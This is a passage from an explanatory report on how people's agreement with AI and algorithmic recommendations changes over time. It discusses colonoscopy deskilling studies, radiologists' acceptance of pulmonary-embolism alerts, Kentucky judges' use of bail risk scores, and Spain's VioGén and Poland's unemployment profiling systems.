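An invented example shows how these errors combine. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist reads it and puts the probability at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. The AI puts it at 60%, or 3 to 2. If the two readings were independent, she should multiply the odds, giving 7 to 2, or about 78%. If she also gives the AI only half the weight it deserves, by taking the square root of its odds, she arrives at about 74%. But if the AI's estimate already takes in everything she saw, the right answer is 60%, so the AI's weak agreement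 has raised her confidence when it should have lowered it.

In this example, underweighting the AI limits the damage from treating it as independent evidence. According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it, but treating the readings as independent can make the AI's help harmful. Because of these errors, they conclude that it would usually be best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

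If staff start by giving a good AI too little weight, a later rise in agreement could be an improvement, as it might have been for Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% accurate AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not follow radiologists through months of routine use, so their study doesn't show whether experience corrects these errors, though they think learning or further training might help.

### Why the results differ

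The results of these experiments seem to differ largely because of what people knew about the AI's accuracy. Agreement with the AI affected reliance most clearly when people had no information about accuracy, as in Lu and Yin's first experiment. Telling people the overall accuracy removed the effect, and students who saw the correct answers could tell a good assistant from a bad one. Many offices are closer to the condition without feedback, because many of their errors are never discovered.

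Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were harder to persuade when they were surer of their first answer, so professionals who have read thousands of scans may give an AI less weight than crowd workers guessing about strangers' dates. But experts can also rely too much on AI. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* accepted about a quarter of the AI's misdiagnoses when they trusted it most.

Whether more agreement is desirable depends on how the AI's accuracy compares with the person's. The AI in the X-ray experiment was better than most of the radiologists, so many of them could have gained by deferring to it more. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* were right on about 74% of cases without help, and their simulated AI on about 71%, so always deferring to it would have slightly lowered their accuracy.

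Most of these experiments also required people to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues chose this order partly because earlier research had found that it reduces overreliance. Many office systems show the recommendation first, so handlers may rely on it more than participants did. A handler who sees "approve" at the top of the screen can also accept it without opening the file. The experiments that asked for an answer first could not measure how often that happens, because participants had to consider each case before they saw the recommendation.

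## Studies of skill loss after AI use

A claims handler who accepts AI recommendations without opening the files gets less practice at judging claims. Her judgement may then weaken, so that she notices fewer problems in the files she does open, has fewer reasons to disagree with the AI, and agrees with it more often. *Ontological deskilling* describes this loss of practice in medicine, where doctors who hand a task to an automated system lose chances to repeat it and to learn from correction.

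A study that finds people perform worse without the AI still needs separate evidence that lack of practice is the cause and that their agreement with the AI has changed. The poor performance may also come from reduced effort rather than deskilling. Someone who can still do the task but concentrates less when the AI is off could recover as soon as they had a reason to try.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had lost an automated accounting system after using it for more than a decade. The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks that this older software had done for them. A claims handler who receives an AI recommendation is still supposed to judge the claim, and if she does, her skill should fade more slowly than the accountants' did.

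### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on skill loss after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

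The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. For their main comparison, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction in late 2021 with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

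Before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a sizeable change.

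A few months of slightly less practice seems unlikely to explain this result. The doctors did at least four fifths as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period as in the first, and they had been doctors for almost 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who regularly use such AI systems become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they make decisions without them. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If that is what happened in Poland, the doctors may still be able to recognise an adenoma but have lost the habit of searching for one.

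### Other explanations for the fall

In the same winter that the AI was introduced, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting procedures both with and without AI. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that doctors doing about twice as many colonoscopies may have paid less attention to each one. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones may have replaced screening examinations, so these figures don't establish that the doctors were busier overall. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were paying less attention.

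Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The statistical analysis adjusted for both differences, but could adjust less fully for the reasons for the examination, which were unknown for 37% of patients.

Results from colonoscopies done with the AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI and 22.4% without it, compared with 28.4% before they ever used it. In randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so doctors with their old skills and the AI's help should have found more adenomas than before. They may have found fewer because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or because doctors rushed every examination. A decline in the doctors' own searching may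 also have cancelled out the AI's help. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that doctors search less. They also conclude that if using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. At the centre that started at 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The best performers may have had the most skill to lose. But luck contributes to unusually good results, so more ordinary ones tend to follow, and the researchers accept that this may explain part of the fall.

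A comparison group, which is needed to estimate Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, would have helped with most of these problems. Polish centres that never introduced AI would have gone through the same winter and suspension of screening, so a fall in their detection rates would have suggested that those events were the cause.

### Detection after the AI was withdrawn

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies from a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed them before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel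 lining) of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | Using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used the AI. After they stopped, their detection rate was not detectably different from their rate before they used it. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase.

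For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI use than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range makes a loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland unlikely, but a smaller loss remains possible. The two studies also used different measures, so a doctor who began to miss only tiny adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but just as well on the Norwegian one.

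Pedersen and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Polish study, offer another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of skill. The Polish conditions are more relevant to offices, because an office that introduces an AI usually keeps it.

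The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The AI made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors even while they were using it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and the researchers suggest that experienced doctors may have been less keen to use it. People who hardly rely on an AI are unlikely to lose skill because of it. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

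Longer exposure has not always led to a decline. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and the better performers kept improving. They also point out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI than with it, which may mean that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could stay level while the doctor got worse at finding serious growths. They add that doctors may improve or decline over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

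Reviews can make the evidence for deskilling look broader than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites another review for the claim that detection fell when doctors returned to unaided work after a period with AI. That sequence matches the Norwegian trial better than the Polish study, but the Norwegian trial found no such fall. The American College of Physicians has still published guidance in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats deskilling as an ethical risk for which doctors themselves are responsible, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). The guidance is a judgement about doctors' duties to their patients and adds no evidence that skills decline.

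### Never acquiring the skill

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an existing skill, from *never-skilling*, in which a person fails to develop a skill because the AI does the thinking that would have built it. Never-skilling can also affect experienced doctors, who may still be new to a particular condition. Likewise, a claims handler with 20 years in the job may never have judged a claim for damaged solar panels before the AI arrived.

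In a randomised trial described in Scientific American, the AI company Anthropic tested how using AI affected what 52 software engineers learned from a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

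Reviewing an AI's work also requires finding errors, so this result bears more directly on agreement than a general loss of knowledge would. The trial assigned engineers at random, so it provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies. But it covered only one task and a quiz soon afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. It also didn't test whether the engineers would accept faulty code from an AI.

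In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors' later independent work and reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain much of the difference in results. An AI that marks a polyp on the screen also shows a trainee what to look for, while one that writes code may leave a programmer with little to work out.

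Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard built a system that varies its help case by case. It can show a full recommendation, show part of an explanation or withhold the answer, taking into account the person's apparent skill, how much they enjoy thinking hard, and the AI's confidence. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, the researchers tested it in two online experiments with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. One version was designed for accurate decisions and another for longer-term learning.

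In both experiments, people using the version that aimed for accuracy decided more accurately than people who always received a recommendation with an explanation. This doesn't establish that the first group learned to decide without help. The design does directly address lack of practice, the first step towards skill loss, because people get a case to practise on whenever the system withholds an answer.

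Deskilling and never-skilling would look different in an office's records. If experienced handlers lose skill (deskilling), their own agreement rates may change over the years. With never-skilling, new handlers don't acquire the skill in the first place, so each person's rate could stay flat while the office's average shifts as they replace people who learned the job without AI. In an editorial that presents no new data, Vaishya and Vaish argue that an experienced surgeon can treat the AI as a second opinion, while a trainee may base all further thinking on its recommendation.

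*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes *mis-skilling*, in which people learn the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses every claim for water damage under a flat roof, and a new handler concludes that the policy excludes such claims. She will then refuse them even in a blind first reading. Her independent match rate rises, just as it would if the AI had improved. Only a comparison with the correct answers can distinguish the two cases.

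### From weaker skill to more agreement

Weaker skill can raise or lower agreement. A less skilled person misses errors she used to catch, so she overrides the AI less often, but she may also see problems where there are none and override it more. The table starts from the handler in the earlier examples, who checks every claim while the AI errs on 8% of them.

| Handler's skill | AI errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Agreement rate | Wrong final decisions |
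|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 5.6% | 4.4% | 90.0% | 6.8% |
| Catches half as many errors | 2.8% | 4.4% | 92.8% | 9.6% |
| Also overturns twice as many correct recommendations | 2.8% | 8.8% | 88.4% | 14.0% |
| Then gives way in half of all disagreements | 1.4% | 4.4% | 94.2% | 11.0% |

If she only misses more errors, agreement rises as the chain predicts. If she also makes more mistaken objections, agreement falls below its starting level, even though her decisions are worse than at any earlier point. Mistaken objections can be common, as they seem to have been among Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

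In the last row, she has noticed that her judgement has become unreliable and defers to the AI more. Her agreement rises to 94.2%, and her wrong decisions fall from 14% to 11%. Deferring more can therefore be sensible for someone who has already lost the skill, although accepting every recommendation would reduce wrong decisions further, to 8%.

People who lose skill are probably more likely to defer to the AI if they notice the loss. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments adopted an assistant's answer far more often when they were unsure of their own, so a handler who had begun to doubt herself would probably agree with the AI more. But people may not notice the loss. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, cites a study in which AI chatbots improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy.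 A handler who was similarly overconfident might keep overriding the AI as confidently as before.

The table also shows the largest rise in agreement that missed errors could explain. The handler originally corrected AI errors in 5.6% of claims, so if she caught none of them, agreement could rise only from 90% to 95.6%. If it rose to 97% with the same AI and similar claims, something else must have contributed, such as more deference or less checking.

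In colonoscopy, a doctor can disagree with the AI by dismissing a spot it marked or by finding a growth it missed. A doctor who searches less thoroughly will find fewer growths that the AI missed, and so will disagree less often in the second way. The fall in unaided detection in Poland is relevant to this second kind of disagreement, but it provides little evidence about whether the doctors became less willing to dismiss false alarms.

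The last step of the chain is therefore an inference. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the Anthropic trial tracked how often the same people agreed with an AI as their unaided skill changed. De Jong notes that researchers who follow AI users over time examine whether people rely on the AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason independently. Some studies do track skill, including one de Jong cites by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, in which chess players who used AI feedback improved or stagnated depending on how they engaged with it. To connect skill with agreement, researchers would need to give the same people regular sessions without AI and record how often they override the AI between those sessions, while keeping the AI unchanged.

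Some doctors question how much a loss of skill would matter. In Rosenbluth's article, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, points out that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without doing harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart as their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial published with the Polish study, replies that AI is different because people must supervise it for as long as it is in use. Its performance can get worse as the world changes. If the claims office's AI began to err in 16% of claims instead of 8%, the handler with her original skill would correct errors in 11.2% of claims and overrule the AI noticeably more often. With half that skill, she would correct errors in 5.6% of claims, the same share as when she had her full skill and the AI erred in 8%.

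## Agreement records from hospitals, courts and police

Hospitals and courts that log both the algorithm's recommendation and the final decision may already have the long-term record of agreement that the skill studies lacked. These logs cover years of real work, but they seldom include the correct answer.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses one to study an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. A large academic health system introduced the AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The study covers 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, which 389 radiologists signed. About half of the scans predate the AI, and the researchers had the AI's answer for 53,880 of the later ones.

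When the AI detects a possible clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a bright orange alert with the suspicious region highlighted. When it detects none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist makes the diagnosis either way. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so they could have started forming their own view. But the hospitals didn't record any such view, so nobody can calculate an independent match rate.

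### A large change in a small group of scans

In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's alerts, diagnosing no clot in scans it had flagged. By year two they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans where the AI found none, and this rate held throughout.

The AI flagged only 10.7% of scans, so this change barely affects the overall agreement rate. The table applies the two rejection rates to 1,000 scans, assuming that the AI flags the same share each year and that radiologists override 2% of its negative readings.

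| Per 1,000 scans | First year | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI flagged | 107 | 107 |
| Alerts rejected | 32 | 13 |
| Clots diagnosed without an alert | 18 | 18 |
| Overall agreement | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Clots diagnosed in total | 93 | 112 |

Radiologists rejected the AI's alerts less than half as often as before, but their overall agreement with the AI rose by only two percentage points. The AI reported no clot on 89% of these scans, so a radiologist who never diagnosed a clot would have agreed with it on all of those.

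We can use the last row to check what happened. If radiologists had simply accepted more of the same alerts, they would have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no clear change in the share of scans with a clot diagnosis, but the monthly share varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a two-point rise. If the share really stayed level, something else must have changed too; perhaps the AI raised fewer false alarms. The researchers report that the platform's interface improved while its core functions stayed the same, but they give only one figure for the share of scans flagged, covering the whole period. Yearly figures for alerts and diagnoses would help settle the question.

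The researchers' averaging method may also have affected the trend. They used simple averages for each period, which apparently give a site with 2,625 scans as much weight as one with 47,175. Three sites started using the AI in 2019, and three more entered the trend data in 2020. If radiologists at the newer sites rejected fewer alerts from the start, the average rejection rate would have fallen even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

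### Differences between radiologists

The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero over the five years. Because many radiologists saw very few alerts, a moderate fall in their willingness to disagree with the AI can bring the median to zero, even if half of them haven't stopped disagreeing altogether. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month while the AI was in use, which at that pace would mean about seven alerts a year. Someone inclined to reject 30% of alerts would have an 8% chance of rejecting none of the seven, and someone inclined to reject 12% would have a 41% chance.

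The fall partly reversed among the radiologists who disagreed most. The radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of alerts at first, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much for a while and then become more independent. Small numbers of alerts could also produce extreme rates, since a radiologist who sees two alerts and rejects one has a rate of 50%. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans, a quarter of the total, together read only 300 scans and saw about 32 alerts.

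The researchers also looked at how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image before signing the report. They divided the radiologists into four groups of 38 or 39.

| Average share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Radiologists who looked least at the AI's evidence disagreed with the AI as often as those who looked most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group relied on their own reading instead of the alerts, while the second group examined the alerts and found reasons to reject some. The differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to chance alone (*p* = 0.029), but the explanation is a guess about what the radiologists were thinking.

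This pattern makes it hard to use such a log to measure the checking rate. Hovering shows interest in the AI's evidence, but a radiologist can study the scan closely without hovering. If the first group, who rarely hovered, had been approving alerts without checking them, they should have had the highest agreement, and they didn't. The log also recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so it can't distinguish a glance from a careful look.

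### Why radiologists rejected fewer alerts

Part of the change may come from who was reading the scans. Of the 389 radiologists who signed the studied scans, 309 did so before the AI arrived and 187 afterwards, so only 107 signed scans in both periods, and 80 appear only after the AI arrived. The yearly figures show the spread of rejection rates among the radiologists working that year and don't follow individuals over time. If a few sceptics left and newcomers trusted the AI from the start, rejections would fall without anyone changing their mind.

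The characteristics the researchers measured don't support this explanation, but don't rule it out either. Women rejected 11.6% of alerts and men 18.0%, but the share of women was slightly lower after the AI arrived, so that change doesn't explain the lower rejection rate. Years of experience had no clear relationship with agreement. A difference in attitudes to AI, which the researchers did not measure, could still matter.

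The shift towards emergency patients explains little of the fall. Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the AI and 75% afterwards, but radiologists rejected alerts at similar rates for emergency patients (15.9%) and others (17.2%). That shift would lower the overall rejection rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The fall also appeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues analysed emergency scans alone. However, the COVID-19 pandemic began during the AI's first year, and emergency patients may also have changed.

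The most favourable explanation is that radiologists learned when the alerts were right. In Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, radiologists gave an AI too little weight, and a 30% rejection rate might reflect the same error. Learning would also explain why the rate fell quickly and then levelled off, because radiologists would stop adjusting once they rejected roughly the share of alerts that were false. But nobody measured that share. Rejecting 12% of alerts would be ideal if exactly those alerts were false, but if 20% were false, radiologists were accepting some alerts for clots that did not exist.

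Follow-up scans provide a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The reported percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected an AI alert on the first scan for only about 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and AI agreed that about 17 of the 26 had no clot and about eight had one. For about 48 other patients, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan that the AI did not flag. On the second scan, both found no clot in 26 of them, and in 15 the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the AI did not.

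These results can't show how many of the original disagreements were mistakes. A clot may form or dissolve between two scans, especially if the patient receives treatment. Patients who return may also be those whose symptoms persisted, so they are a poor guide to the majority who don't return. The radiologist who makes the second diagnosis also has the AI's help. Even with more follow-up scans, researchers would need to divide them by year to see whether radiologists got better at choosing which alerts to reject.

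Automation bias that grew as radiologists got used to the AI would produce much the same curve as learning. Radiologists were also busier. The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the AI and 10.4 afterwards, and complacency research suggests that people check automation less carefully when they have other work competing for their attention. But if tiredness made radiologists defer to the AI, they should have rejected clearly fewer alerts at night. They rejected 15.4% at night and 18.5% during the day, a difference that could easily be chance.

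The levelling off is some evidence against a feedback loop in which agreement keeps leading to more agreement. Radiologists still rejected about one alert in eight after years of use. But they could have become too trusting before their agreement levelled off, so the plateau doesn't show that their trust was justified.

We also can't tell from the time records whether radiologists looked less carefully. The average time between a doctor ordering a scan and the radiologist diagnosing a clot rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists were not rushing, but most of those hours may be waiting time. If radiologists cut a ten-minute reading to five minutes, the total would barely change.

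The researchers also report that patient deaths were roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year were almost level, at 11.7% and 11.8%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a larger increase than chance would readily produce. Sicker patients or the pandemic may well explain the rise, so it is poor evidence that the AI did harm. Still, the rise makes the death rates a weak basis for concluding that radiologists' decisions stayed as good as before.

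Radiologists may also have rejected fewer alerts because of institutional incentives. A radiologist who rejects an alert and misses a clot leaves a record of having overruled a correct warning, and hospitals that worry about missed diagnoses and lawsuits may encourage staff to go along with the AI. This would explain why radiologists rejected fewer alerts but, on average, went on diagnosing clots that the AI had not flagged. However, the rate of those diagnoses started at only 2% or 3%, so it had little room to fall, and it did fall steadily for the median radiologist, as automation bias or learning would predict.

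Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't choose between these explanations because they don't know which alerts were correct or what each radiologist would have diagnosed without the AI. They plan to estimate the AI's effect on skill and outcomes using its staggered introduction and the nearly random way hospitals assign patients to radiologists. A more direct approach would be to have specialists reread a sample of flagged scans from different years without seeing the AI's answer or the original diagnosis.

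### Judges who returned to their old habits

Agreement with an algorithm can also fall after its introduction, as it seems to have among judges in Kentucky. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and whether to require money bail. Kentucky made judges use a risk assessment, which scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. For defendants scored as low or moderate risk, the recommendation is release without money bail, but judges can override it.

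Stevenson pointed out in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that most research on risk assessment tools was about what should happen if judges used them, with almost no evidence of what did happen. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if Kentucky judges had followed every recommendation, but they rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overruling the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

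The earlier formula for agreement gives a rough idea of how little the recommendations changed judges' decisions. Suppose that the 63% released before the requirement are the cases in which judges would have matched the algorithm anyway. Judges would then have initially disagreed with it in the other 37%, and the four-point increase in releases would give a switch fraction of 4/37, or about 11%. This estimate counts any release as agreement, even if the judge also required money, and assumes that nothing else affected releases at the same time.

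The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of this small initial gain in the release rate had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Because the algorithm recommended release for these defendants, the drop means that judges were following it less. A change in the kinds of crime defendants were charged with could also have contributed, so the release rate is a less direct measure of agreement than a count of overrides.

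A statewide average can hide large differences among judges and defendants. In a longer brief, the American Constitution Society (2018) notes that some judges follow such recommendations most of the time and others only rarely. The Intercept also cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Overrides can therefore introduce bias as well as correct errors, so conditional agreement should be measured by group of people as well as by kind of recommendation.

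Judges in Virginia also appeared to use risk scores less over time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied judges who saw a score when sentencing people for serious crimes. At first, the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. The study found no robust evidence that this change in sentences reduced reoffending.

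These judges may have learned that the scores were of little use, or they may have drifted back to habits that were no better, so their behavior doesn't prove that people keep their independence. Some disagreements may also have been about how much risk is acceptable rather than about accuracy. A judge can accept that a defendant has a 10% chance of reoffending and still think 10% is too high for release, whereas a radiologist and an AI are both trying to establish whether there is a clot.

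### The personal cost of an override

The hospital and the Kentucky courts also differ in what can happen to someone who overrides the algorithm. Suppose a claims handler disagrees with a recommendation and believes that she is right with probability *q*. Let *B*ₒ be the personal cost to her of a wrong override, *B*ₐ the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, and *t* the cost of any extra work that an override takes. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

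*q* > (*B*ₒ + *t*)/(*B*ₒ + *B*ₐ)

If she would be blamed equally for overriding a correct recommendation and accepting a wrong one, and overriding takes no extra work, she overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure the recommendation is wrong. That threshold rises to 80% if overriding a correct recommendation brings four times as much blame as accepting a wrong one, and falls to 20% if the reverse is true. If the blame is equal but overriding requires a form, and she minds the form half as much as the blame for one mistake, the threshold is 75%.

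An office that starts asking for written reasons could therefore see its agreement rate jump the same month. That jump wouldn't prove that handlers had stopped checking. They might read every file as carefully as before and trust the AI no more, but keep their weaker objections to themselves. The final decisions might still get worse, because some of the objections they withheld would have been correct.

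The Intercept reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Judges also have a reason to override a recommendation to release someone, because they may be criticised if that person then commits a crime. If they keep a harmless defendant in jail instead, nobody learns that release would have been safe.

Radiologists probably face the opposite pressure when the AI flags a clot, because wrongly rejecting the alert is the mistake others are most likely to discover. The desire to avoid blame could therefore raise agreement in the hospital and lower it in court, even if the two algorithms were equally accurate. This is an inference, since neither study measured how much blame people expected or whether it influenced them.

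### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. An officer enters the woman's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The police then choose protective measures for that level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that women with the lowest scores get an occasional discreet check, while those with the highest may get an alarm button.

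Officers can raise a score by hand if they think the risk is higher. AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision systems, cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that, according to officials, police accepted the scores about 95% of the time. It also reports that Spain trains its officers to overrule the algorithm when the evidence calls for it.

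Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered several times from 2018 to examine VioGén confidentially and free of charge. The Spanish ministry welcomed the offer but did not act on it. Eticas then reconstructed the system's behaviour from outside, with help from the Ana Bella Foundation. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own risk score. Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm.

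That conclusion may be right, but the figure doesn't establish it unless we also know how often the officers would have reached the software's score on their own. If they would have done so in 90% of cases, the software changed the result in 5%, but if they would have done so in 50%, it changed the result in 45%.

The questionnaire makes the figure even harder to interpret. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can emphasise this when entering her answers, and the software may then produce a high score that needs no override. The officer's judgement has affected the outcome, but the record shows only agreement. Conversely, a hurried officer could enter incomplete answers and accept the low score they produce.

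The outcomes are more concerning than the agreement rate. Spain's Interior Ministry told reporters that about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk had reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The Star cites a judicial review of 98 of these killings, in which 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

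Counting any of these cases as overreliance requires knowing that the officer kept the automatic score despite evidence that should have led to a higher one. The 55 deaths alone also can't show how well the scores rank risk. If most women receive low scores, many of the killings could involve women with low scores even when each faces a much smaller risk than a woman with a high score. A useful audit would sample the scores that officers kept, give the original evidence to experienced assessors who can't see the score, and count how often they assign a higher one.

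Raising a score can commit the police to more work, including closer monitoring of the woman's safety, while keeping it adds none. An officer who keeps a low score can also blame the software if something goes wrong, although that might not protect them much if the evidence of danger was obvious. This doesn't show that workload or fear of blame caused the 95% agreement rate, but auditors should ask officers what happens to them when they change a score.

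### Disagreement that leaves no override

In Poland's job centres, a lot of judgement could enter before an algorithm produced its result. Between 2014 and 2019, a system sorted unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, which publishes reports on technology and rights. It used personal details and a computer-based interview, gave each entry from 0 to 8 points, and chose a profile based on the total. The profile determined what kinds of help a person could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

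The counsellors chose how to record each answer. For the question about the main obstacle to finding work, the software offered 22 possible replies. The person being interviewed did not see these options. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the ministry advised counsellors to hide them because it worried that people would manipulate their answers.

If someone mentioned both poor health and a lack of transport, the counsellor had to decide which to enter. A counsellor who disliked the likely result of one answer could enter the other and avoid an override. This would be hard to detect from final decisions, or to distinguish from an honest attempt to fit complicated circumstances into one of 22 categories. An organisation with a similar tool would need to record changes to the inputs as well as to the result.

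Checking the result was also difficult because the scoring rules were secret. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that the ministry repeatedly refused to release them to researchers, activists and the public. It is hard to argue that a score is wrong without knowing how it was calculated, so even a sceptical counsellor who didn't know the rules might accept a doubtful profile.

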